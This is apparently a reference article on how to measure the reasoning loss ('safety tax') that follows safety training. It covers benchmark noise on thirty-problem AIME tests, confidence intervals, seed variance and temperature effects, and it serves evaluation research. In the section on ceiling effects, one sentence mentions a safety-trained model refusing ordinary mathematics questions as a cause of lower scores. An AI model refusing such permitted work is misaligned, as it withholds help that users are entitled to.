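# Measuring the safety tax reliably on small, noisy reasoning benchmarks

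## What a safety tax claim says and how it is tested

The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a language model loses when its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers estimate it by comparing the model's scores on a set of problems, usually in mathematics, science or coding, before and after that training. A large loss gives developers a reason to skimp on safety.

Two papers from early 2025 reached opposite conclusions about the safety tax. In February, *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented a dataset of safe responses and reported that two models trained on it became safer while keeping their performance on six mathematics and coding tests. In March, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a larger model reasoned worse after training on 1,000 examples from the same dataset, and described this result as contradicting the earlier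 one. Later papers also disagree. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data will "inevitably" bring, whereas *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method and credits it with effectively eliminating the tax.

This dispute is partly about real differences between models and training data, but some of it may be noise, because some tests are so small that a score can move by several points even when the model has not changed.

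### Models, tests and judges

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer; OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. According to Wang and colleagues, reasoning models have nearly the same structure as earlier chat models. They differ in their training, which uses reinforcement learning, imitation of long worked solutions, or both.

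Safety training is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them safely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely. Example responses vary widely between datasets. In Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal dataset, every chain of thought is the same short sentence declining to answer, followed by a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long deliberation about what the user might want and what harm could follow. A model that imitates DirectRefusal may well learn to think briefly as well as to refuse, and thinking briefly makes it worse at hard mathematics problems.

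The hard mathematics problems usually come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its two yearly papers contain thirty problems altogether, each with an integer answer that a program can check. Researchers often add GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style mathematics problems. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME, 0.5 on GPQA Diamond and 0.2 on MATH-500.

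The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Most models pick each token with some randomness, which the temperature setting controls. At any temperature above zero, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers sample several answers to each problem and report the share that are correct, written avg@k for k answers. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, and researchers usually generate only one answer per problem.

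Safety also has to be scored, but it has no answer key, so a safety judge (a classifier, a language model or a simple rule) labels each response to a harmful prompt as safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of responses labeled unsafe. Jiang and colleagues tried four judges on the same responses: a search for stock refusal phrases, OpenAI's moderation service, a language model fine-tuned for judging, and Llama-Guard, a safety classifier. They chose Llama-Guard because it agreed best with human labels. Huang and colleagues used a different classifier, from the BeaverTails project, on a different set of prompts, so the safety gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

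### The tax as a quantity

Sun and colleagues give a formal definition that makes the idea precise. Let J(M) be the expected reasoning score of a model M. To picture it, draw a problem at random from the whole population of problems that the test stands for, let M answer it under fixed settings, mark the answer 1 or 0, and average over every problem and every answer that could have come up. If M₀ is the model before safety training and M₁ the model after it, then

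tax = J(M₀) − J(M₁).

Researchers cannot observe J directly, so they estimate the tax from a few answers to each problem in a single set. If a model solves 18 of 30 problems before safety training and 16 after it, the estimated tax is 6.7 percentage points. The true tax could be zero, twice that figure, or negative, meaning the model improved.

Sun and colleagues set the tax to zero whenever the model improves. This rule is harmless when applied to the true tax, but applying it to estimates biases them upward. If the true tax is zero and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 5 points, counting every apparent gain as zero makes the estimates average 5/√(2π), or about 2 points, by a calculation made for this reference. A collection of studies that treated gains this way would show a tax where none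 existed. Using the signed difference, with gains as negative numbers, avoids this bias.

The definition also does not identify what caused the change. Sun and colleagues train on safety data and reasoning data together to protect the model's ability. If the final model matches the original, the safety data may have done no harm, or the extra reasoning practice may have offset the harm. For a single training step, they address this by comparing the joint update with an update on reasoning data alone, and their method removes the part of the safety update that conflicts with reasoning. Their argument uses a first-order approximation, which is accurate for small steps. For a whole training run, the equivalent comparison is with a model trained on the reasoning data alone.

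Conversely, a model that loses ability after training on refusals may have been harmed by the style of the examples rather than their safety content. Jiang and colleagues paired the instructions from SafeChain with safe replies from GPT-3.5, an older chat model, and trained on those. One of their two models then lost more than half its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, while training on SafeChain itself left that score about the same. Because the instructions were the same in both cases, the form of the responses probably caused most of the drop.

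### From alignment tax to safety tax

The idea of a safety tax is older than reasoning models. Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. The wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, defines the term more broadly as any additional cost of making AI aligned, and lists "safety tax" as a synonym.

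Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the safety tax by comparing test scores with and without a prompt placed before each question. The prompt contained fourteen example conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, hence the section title "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. They also found that the formatting of the Lambada questions changed the score far more than the prompt did, and warned that stronger interventions might lower scores more than a prompt does.

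Huang and colleagues gave "safety tax" its current, narrower meaning, which is a loss of reasoning ability in a reasoning model after safety training. Later papers, such as *ThinkSafe* (2026), credit them with the term. But usage is still loose. Wang and colleagues use "safety tax" and "alignment tax" interchangeably and include losses in conversation and general problem solving.

### Three claims of different reach

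The claim "safety training reduced reasoning accuracy" can mean that one model got worse, that one training method makes models worse, or that safety training in general does. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that one particular safety-trained model reasons worse than the model it came from. This is a checkpoint claim, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a trained model. To support it, researchers need only run the two checkpoints on the same problems under the same settings, with enough problems and enough answers to tell a loss from chance. They don't need to retrain anything. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives the example of a company that builds a blood-cell classifier into a medical instrument. The company will sell that one classifier, so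 it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model is in the same position.

A recipe claim is that a given training procedure, with its data, method and settings, tends to reduce ability. Dietterich's example is a mail program that learns what each user considers junk mail. The seller must choose a learning algorithm without seeing the classifiers it will produce. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, similarly distinguish an "artifact" from the "procedure" that created it. Training involves chance because the random seed determines the order of the examples and often the starting values of some weights, so each run produces only one of the procedure's possible outcomes. The quantity in a recipe claim is J(M₀) minus the average of J over all the models the recipe could have produced, and researchers can estimate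 that average only by training several times. Collecting more answers from a single trained model makes the estimate for that model more precise but does not reduce the variation between runs.

That variation can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between their recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. On a test of 1,000 items, with greedy decoding, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. They estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 training runs of each, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and the run that scored 68.7 accounts for nearly all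 of it here. Still, a researcher who trained each recipe only once could have gotten that low run without knowing it was unusual.

AIME scores show a similar scatter. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), three runs of one recipe on a small model, again differing only in the training seed, scored 45.0, 42.1 and 38.3 on AIME 2026 with eight answers per problem. On AIME 2025, the same three models scored within one point of one another. Some of the scatter must come from sampling answers rather than from training, and three scores per test cannot separate the two. Neither of these experiments involved safety training, so they show how much fine-tuning results can vary but don't measure the variation for any particular safety recipe.

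Changing the seed may not capture all the chance variation in a result. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of chance at a time across five machine-learning tasks. The choice of data caused the most variation, and the search for good training settings added about as much as the random starting weights. For a safety recipe, this suggests redrawing the safety examples too, especially where researchers have picked 1,000 from a much larger pool. The safety score needs the same care, because in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the measured safety of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints shifted, often substantially, with every factor studied.

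The choice of starting model also limits what a study can claim. Most safety tax studies begin from one published reasoning model, which Sellam and colleagues would call a fixed baseline. Repeated training from that baseline shows how much the recipe reduces that model's reasoning performance. To make the same claim about a class of reasoning models, researchers need several starting models, each compared with its own safety-trained version.

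The broadest claim is that safety training in general reduces reasoning ability. Testing it requires evidence across starting models, datasets and training methods, and Dietterich calls the corresponding question about learning algorithms perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in the field. The evidence so far suggests that the loss depends heavily on the training recipe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one 7-billion-parameter model kept more of its reasoning ability when the safety examples were refined before training. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on safety data degraded reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledge that their result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, although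 they also write of a trade-off that seems "unavoidable". A single recipe that made a model safer without reducing its reasoning ability would show that the trade-off is avoidable, but failing to detect a loss on a small test does not establish that there was none.

The two papers from early 2025 conflict less than they appear to, because each could be right about the checkpoints it tested. Jiang and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, about 55% of which answer harmless requests. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from another developer on 1,000 examples, all of them responses to harmful requests. They also saw a much smaller loss in a model from the DeepSeek family, which had generated the SafeChain responses. They conjectured that safety data does less damage when it is close to a model's own way of writing. To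 find out whether the data, the model or chance made the difference, researchers would have to train the same starting models on both versions of the dataset, several times each.

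## Why a score on thirty problems is noisy

Retraining would separate the effect of a recipe from luck in training, but each trained model's score on thirty problems would still depend partly on luck. The score could change if the model answered the same problems again (sampling noise) or if the examiners had set different problems (problem noise). Collecting more answers to the same problems reduces only the sampling noise, so a score averaged over 64 attempts can look very precise and still be a poor estimate of how well the model reasons.

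### Where the variance comes from

Suppose a test has n problems drawn at random from a large population of similar problems, and the model writes k independent answers to each. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model solves problem i on a single attempt. An answer to problem i scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of k scores has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k.

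The probabilities pᵢ also differ from problem to problem. By the law of total variance, the average score on a randomly drawn problem has variance B + W/k. Here B is the between-problem variance, meaning the variance of pᵢ over the population of problems, and W is the average within-problem variance, meaning the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The test score is the mean of n such averages, so

variance of avg@k = (B + W/k) / n.

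The square root of this variance is the standard error of the score. The term B/n is the problem noise and W/(nk) is the sampling noise. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) prove the same formula in *Beyond the Singular*, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same split, calling the two parts "data variance" and "prediction variance".

Suppose a model solves a third of all problems with probability 0.95, a third with probability 0.5 and a third with probability 0.05, and a thirty-problem test contains ten of each. The model's true score is 50%. The within-problem variances are 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.0475, so their mean, W, is 0.115. The between-problem variance, B, is 0.135. The table shows the resulting standard errors in percentage points, calculated for this report.

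| Answers per problem (k) | Sampling noise | Problem noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

The squares of the two kinds of noise add, so 6.2 points of sampling noise and 6.7 points from the choice of problems give a total of 9.1. Going from one answer per problem to ten removes about two thirds of the sampling noise. Adding more answers after that barely reduces the total, because it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of problems.

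Sampling more answers per question also reduces noise on larger tests, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, on the 756 questions of MuSR, a reasoning test. The standard error was 1.65 points with a single greedy answer per question and 1.00 with fifty sampled answers. On the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, the same change lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.39 points.

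The right standard error depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model would get about the same score if it answered the same thirty problems again, the standard error only needs to include sampling noise. The safety tax concerns the whole population of problems, so its standard error also needs to include problem noise. Some of the problem noise cancels when two models answer the same problems, which is the main reason to compare them problem by problem.

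Researchers can estimate both parts from ordinary test logs. The standard deviation of the thirty per-problem averages, divided by √30, estimates the standard error with both kinds of noise included. To estimate sampling noise alone, they can compute p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) for each problem, where p̂ᵢ is the observed share of correct answers, then average these values, divide by n(k − 1) and take the square root. This needs at least two answers per problem, because with only one, researchers cannot tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard problem or an unlucky attempt.

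A common shortcut treats every problem as equally hard. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), a paper on reducing the compute needed for long reasoning, approximates the variance of avg@k as p(1 − p)/(nk), with a single p for the whole test. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.1 points at k = 64. That is too large for a rerun of the same problems, where the right figure is 0.8, and far too small for a claim about reasoning in general, where it is 6.8. The shortcut divides the between-problem variance by k, but sampling more answers per problem doesn't reduce that variance.

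### More problems or more samples

Suppose researchers can afford N answers in total and must decide how to spread them. Since N = nk, the formula becomes

variance = B/n + W/N.

The sampling part depends only on the total number of answers, N, so it stays the same however those answers are divided among problems. The problem part shrinks as the number of problems, n, grows. The best plan for generalizing beyond the test is therefore to collect one answer to each of N different problems. In the example, 64 answers to each of thirty problems make 1,920 answers and give a standard error of 6.8 points. The same number of answers gives 2.5 points with 240 problems and eight answers each, and 1.1 points with 1,920 problems and one answer each.

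In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers and compared it with the original. With 32 answers per problem, the 95% interval for the change in score was 7.7 points wide on AIME 2024 and 8.7 on AIME 2025. On the sixty problems together it was 5.7 points wide, about as narrow as doubling the number of problems should make it.

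Adding problems reduces noise much less when they are versions of the same question. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) examined GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each. A model that can solve one version of a question can usually solve the others, so the extra versions add little information.

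Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between problems that share a source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for these templates. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. For the same reason, rewriting the thirty AIME problems with new numbers would probably be a poor way to enlarge the test. A shared source matters much less when its problems have little in common. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the estimated ρ for tasks from the same code repository was only 0.037. Forty tasks from two repositories were still worth about 26 tasks picked at random.

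Researchers often do not have hundreds of fresh problems of AIME quality. Older AIME papers are easy to find, but a model may have seen their solutions in training. Drawing extra samples on the same thirty problems is then an easy way to remove some of the noise, and it is the right choice when the claim concerns only those problems.

### What repeated runs show

Several groups have measured sampling noise directly by running the same model on the same test many times. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, the forty-problem 2023 AMC (an easier contest) and MATH-500. They ran each model twenty times, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens it samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with scores varying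 most on the two small tests.

The upper end of that range, 15 points, cannot be a standard deviation on AIME. For a single run on thirty problems, the standard deviation from sampling is largest when the model solves each problem with probability 0.5, where it is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points are more plausibly the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the same paper's main results, which use ten runs per model, most of the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, and the highest is 8.9. The 6.2 points in the worked example are typical of these models.

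Noise of this size can easily make a method look better or worse than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated OpenRS, a family of small models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, one of these models averaged 28.9 and the model it started from averaged 28.7. If the starting model had been the one with a single lucky run instead, the comparison would have shown a loss. If the training had also been safety training, researchers might have called the loss a safety tax.

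Hochlehnert and colleagues advise at least ten runs on small tests because they found that the variance of the average drops sharply by then. Ten is a sensible minimum, but some noise remains. The standard error falls gradually, with the inverse square root of the number of runs, so ten runs cut it to about a third. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a two-point loss would still be hard to detect.

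More runs on one machine also do not remove differences between machines. The same study repeated its evaluations on five computing clusters and found that one model's AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. Some of this must be sampling noise. If a single run has a standard deviation of 5 points, this reference calculates that the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would usually differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. Hardware and software may account for the rest, so researchers should score the original and the safety-trained model on the same setup.

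Larger models' scores vary just as much. For the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran several models fifty times each on AIME 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's scores ranged from 30% to 70%, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. These ranges come from smoothed plots, which stretch the extremes, so the DeepSeek model's reported standard deviation of 5.8 points is a better measure of the spread. According to the report, two averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points. With a standard deviation of 5.8, a gap of at least 5 points would arise by chance about one time in six, although a gap of 10 would be rare.

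More recent measurements show that scores are still noisy at the values of k researchers now use. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) generated 128 answers to each AIME 2024 problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and divided them into sixteen avg@8 evaluations. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, close to the 2.2 in the worked example. On an 83-problem AMC set, the standard deviation was 0.9 points. The shortcut, which treats every problem as equally hard for the model, would give about 2.9 points for AIME, so the measurement fits the full formula better, though sixteen evaluations give only a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues also computed pass@8, the share of problems the model solves at least once in eight attempts. Its standard deviation on the same AIME answers was 5.5 points, so it is much worse for detecting a small loss.

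Gkountouras and colleagues scored three fixed checkpoints on AIME 2024 at avg@32, using three sampling seeds for each. The standard deviations were 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 in the worked example. They treat differences of a point or less as noise. This rule is lenient, because if two independent scores each have a standard deviation of 1 point, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a two-point gap would not be unusual.

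*The Markovian Thinker* used a larger pool of 512 answers to each AIME 2025 problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across thousands of redraws from this pool, avg@16 scores spanned several points, avg@32 scores were still noisy, and avg@128 scores were tightly concentrated. The paper therefore reports avg@128 and recommends at least 64 answers per problem, which is good advice for dealing with sampling noise.

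None of these experiments changed the problems, so they don't measure problem noise. The best evidence for it comes from comparing different years of AIME. Abdin and colleagues tested models on the years from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between them, with most models doing substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 69.3 on AIME 2024 and 51.5 on AIME 2025, Phi-4-reasoning scored 74.6 and 63.1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7 and 70.4.

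In the worked example, the difference between a model's scores on two independent thirty-problem exams would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, even if the model answered each problem an unlimited number of times. Gaps of 8 to 18 points are therefore not surprising. The choice of problems may not be the only cause, since one year's exam can be harder for every model and models may have seen the older problems. The examiners also aim for a similar mix of easy and hard problems each year, which should make the exams more alike than random draws. Whatever the causes, a model's score on one year's exam is a rough guide to its score on the next.

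### Intervals for thirty problems

Researchers who report uncertainty usually add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. This normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. For a model that gives one answer to each of n problems and gets a share θ̂ of them right, the interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n).

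Thirty problems are often too few for confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) to be reliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many tests with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 problems, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer problems the rate was lower. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

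The formula's main problem is that it estimates the standard error from the same score whose uncertainty it is meant to measure. As luck pushes a score closer to 100%, the interval gets narrower even though the score is more misleading. If the true accuracy is 90%, the normal interval from thirty problems contains it only 81% of the time, according to an exact calculation made for this reference. When the model gets everything right, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals for real models on one of the two AIME 2025 papers, along with intervals that extended beyond 100%.

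The Wilson interval avoids this by turning the question around. For each possible true accuracy θ, it uses the standard error that θ itself implies, and it keeps every θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving this inequality gives an interval that always stays between 0 and 100% and whose center is slightly closer to 50% than the observed score. With thirty problems and a true accuracy of 90%, the interval contains the true accuracy 97% of the time.

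A Bayesian interval comes from a probability distribution for the true accuracy, updated with the results. Bowyer and colleagues start with a uniform distribution, which treats all accuracies as equally likely. After c correct and w wrong answers, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + w), or Beta(29, 3) for 28 correct answers out of thirty. The interval covers the middle 95% of this distribution. The intervals below, in percent, were calculated for this reference.

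| Correct out of 30 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.1 to 67.9 | 33.2 to 66.8 | 33.1 to 66.9 |
| 28 | 84.4 to 102.3 | 78.7 to 98.2 | 78.6 to 98.0 |
| 30 | 100 to 100 | 88.6 to 100 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for scores near 50%, where every interval is more than 30 points wide, but it matters a great deal for scores near 100%. A model that solves 28 of thirty problems could have a true accuracy of 80%, which the normal interval excludes.

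These formulas assume one answer per problem. If researchers sample several answers per problem, entering the total number of answers as n can make the interval too narrow. Thirty problems with 64 answers each give 1,920 answers, and a Wilson interval that treated them as independent would extend only about 2 points either way for a score of 50%. In the worked example, an interval that allowed for the choice of problems would extend about 13 points either way.

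Bowyer and colleagues faced the same difficulty with reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. In their simulations, the only method that maintained its nominal coverage at every test size was a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own probability of success. This model also suits avg@k if we treat each problem as a passage and its k answers as the questions.

### Ceiling and floor effects

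Even a precise score can miss a loss in reasoning ability if the problems are too easy or too hard for the model. The score can't fall on a problem the model never solves, because it is already zero. When the model always solves a problem, the score falls only if the loss is large enough to cause some failures. Safety training could therefore weaken a strong model considerably without changing its score on easy problems.

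Suppose that safety training multiplies the odds of solving each problem by 0.6. In the worked example, the probability of solving each of the ten middle problems falls from 0.5 to 0.375, a loss of 12.5 points. The problems at 0.95 lose 3.1 points each, and those at 0.05 lose 1.9. The test score falls by 5.8 points, and the ten middle problems account for 71% of the fall. If the model had instead solved all thirty problems with probability 0.99, the same change in odds would have lowered its score by 0.7 points.

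Scores near the ceiling also vary less from run to run. Abdin and colleagues noticed that the models with the highest and lowest averages had narrower distributions, which follows from the formula because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is small near 0 and 1. But a small standard deviation on a saturated test does not mean the test is good at finding a tax, because the loss shrinks faster than the noise. With 64 answers per problem, the 5.8-point fall is 7.5 times the sampling noise of the original model's score, while the 0.7-point fall on the easy test is 2.9 times the noise. Researchers would need nearly seven times as many answers on the easy test to see the loss equally clearly.

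This calculation assumes that training changes the odds of solving every problem by the same factor, but real training may not. A model that learns to think briefly may fail mostly on problems that need long reasoning. If a model starts refusing ordinary mathematics questions, its accuracy will drop even on problems it used to solve every time.

Floor effects are common in small models. Gkountouras and colleagues sampled their 4-billion-parameter model 256 to 512 times on each AIME 2024 problem, and it never solved seven of the thirty, so the test effectively had 23 problems. If safety training lowered this model's accuracy on those 23 by an average of 4 points, its score on all thirty would fall by only 3.1 points. In one evaluation on their AMC set, with 32 answers per problem, the model never solved ten of the 83 problems, solved 48 of them more than three quarters of the time, and fell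 in between on the other 25.

Carelessly dropping uninformative problems can make a safety tax appear where none exists. Suppose researchers run the original model once, keep only the problems it solved, and then compare the safety-trained model on those. The original model's score is 100% by construction. If the model in the worked example attempted the selected problems again without any further training, it would average 77%. The 23-point drop is regression to the mean, because some of the original successes were lucky.

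More answers weaken this effect but do not always remove it. In the AMC evaluation, seven problems had success rates between 50% and 75%, averaging 62.9%. When Gkountouras and colleagues drew 32 fresh answers to each from the same model, the average fell to 50.9%. In the other groups, the two averages differed by no more than about a point. Researchers who select problems by difficulty should therefore use one set of answers to choose them and a fresh set to score the original model.

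How useful AIME is depends on the model being tested. Most safety tax experiments use small or medium-sized open models, and many of these still score far below the maximum. Gkountouras and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.1 on AIME 2026 with 32 answers per problem and without its long reasoning mode. They used 29 problems, excluding one whose statement was in dispute. The small model retrained with three seeds, described earlier, scored somewhat higher on the same contest. Scores in this range leave room for a loss to show, although not on the problems that the model already almost always fails.

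AIME is probably close to useless for detecting small losses in the strongest models. In spring 2025, Abdin and colleagues already listed AIME 2025 scores of 86.7 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82.5 for o3-mini at high effort. Leading models have become far more capable since then, and most AIME problems are likely to be easy for them. Developers who want to measure a safety tax in such a model need harder problems, ideally many that the original model solves about half the time.

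MATH-500 has far less problem noise than AIME because it has many more problems, but most of them are so easy for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model that they would not reveal a modest loss. In the experiments of Hochlehnert and colleagues, the model averaged 94.1 on MATH-500, compared with 52.3 on AIME 2024 and 39.0 on AIME 2025.

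## Temperature and greedy decoding

Researchers can remove most sampling noise without collecting extra answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give nearly the same answer to a problem every time. The resulting score can still be a poor measure of ability, because many reasoning models perform unusually badly at temperature zero. A comparison made there can show a loss or a gain that disappears at the settings people normally use.

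### What the settings do

At each step, a language model gives every token j in its vocabulary a score zⱼ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token j = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T),

where T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T exaggerates the differences between scores. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have probabilities of 73%, 23% and 4% at T = 0.6. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, which is why temperature zero means greedy decoding.

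Another setting, top-p, cuts off unlikely tokens. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the two most likely tokens in the example total 96%, so the software drops the 4% token, and the other two rise to 76% and 24%. The cutoff matters in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long because even rare bad choices add up.

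The most probable next token does not always lead to the most probable answer. For example, a model might start a problem with one flawed approach 40% of the time and with each of three sound approaches 20% of the time. If the approach decides the answer, the model solves the problem 60% of the time at temperature 1 but never with greedy decoding, which always takes the flawed approach. If the 40% approach were sound and the other three were flawed, greedy decoding would always succeed and sampling would succeed 40% of the time. A greedy score therefore measures success on one path per problem and is not a noise-free version of pass@1.

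The path that greedy decoding follows can change after very little training. Suppose a model prefers a sound approach to a flawed one by 51% to 49%, and safety training reverses those figures. The model's sampled success rate on the problem falls by 2 points, while its greedy score falls from 1 to 0. Other problems will flip the other way, but with only thirty problems the flips may not cancel. The difference between two greedy scores can be about as noisy as the difference between two single sampled runs. The noise is harder to notice, though, because rerunning the greedy test gives much the same numbers.

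### How far scores move

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effects of temperature and top-p on the same nine models and three tests from their study of random seeds. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9, and averaged over several seeds at each step. A model's average score changed by up to 15 points depending on the temperature. When they varied top-p in the same way at a temperature of 0.8, scores changed by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores, whereas higher top-p improved accuracy without making scores less stable.

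Some of this movement must be chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, this report calculates that the highest and lowest of eleven ten-run averages will differ by about 5 points even when the setting has no effect, and that the largest such gap among nine models will be about 7 points. The 15-point effect of temperature is well above 7 points, but the 8-point effect of top-p is only slightly above it, although the general upward trend suggests that some of the top-p effect is real.

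Low temperatures hurt reasoning models largely because the models get stuck repeating the same text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled twenty responses to each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem at six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least twenty times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures. Some were distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

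Their explanation is imperfect learning. Suppose that in the training examples the right next step is to make progress 70% of the time and to restate something earlier 30% of the time. If the model hasn't learned which of five possible steps makes progress, it gives each one 14%. Restating is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice, and greedy decoding picks it again and again. Each repetition also raises the probability the model assigns to further repetition. A higher temperature helps the model break out of the loop but doesn't correct the learning error, and the distilled models still produced longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures.

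This matters for the safety tax because many studies of it start from small distilled models. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) scored DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with both sampling and greedy decoding. On AIME 2024 it got 26.7 with four sampled answers per problem and 13.3 with greedy decoding. Its average over six mathematics tests was 53.6 with sampling and 38.7 with greedy decoding. A shorter token limit in the greedy runs may explain part of the gap. They also trained this model in several ways, four times each, and found that greedy decoding made the results noisier. The standard deviation of the six-test average between training seeds was 0.4 to 1.7 points with sampling and 2.0 to 9.6 with greedy decoding. With sampling, a version trained on just 56 selected problems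 scored 0.4 points higher than a version trained on the full set, but with greedy decoding it scored 6.8 points lower.

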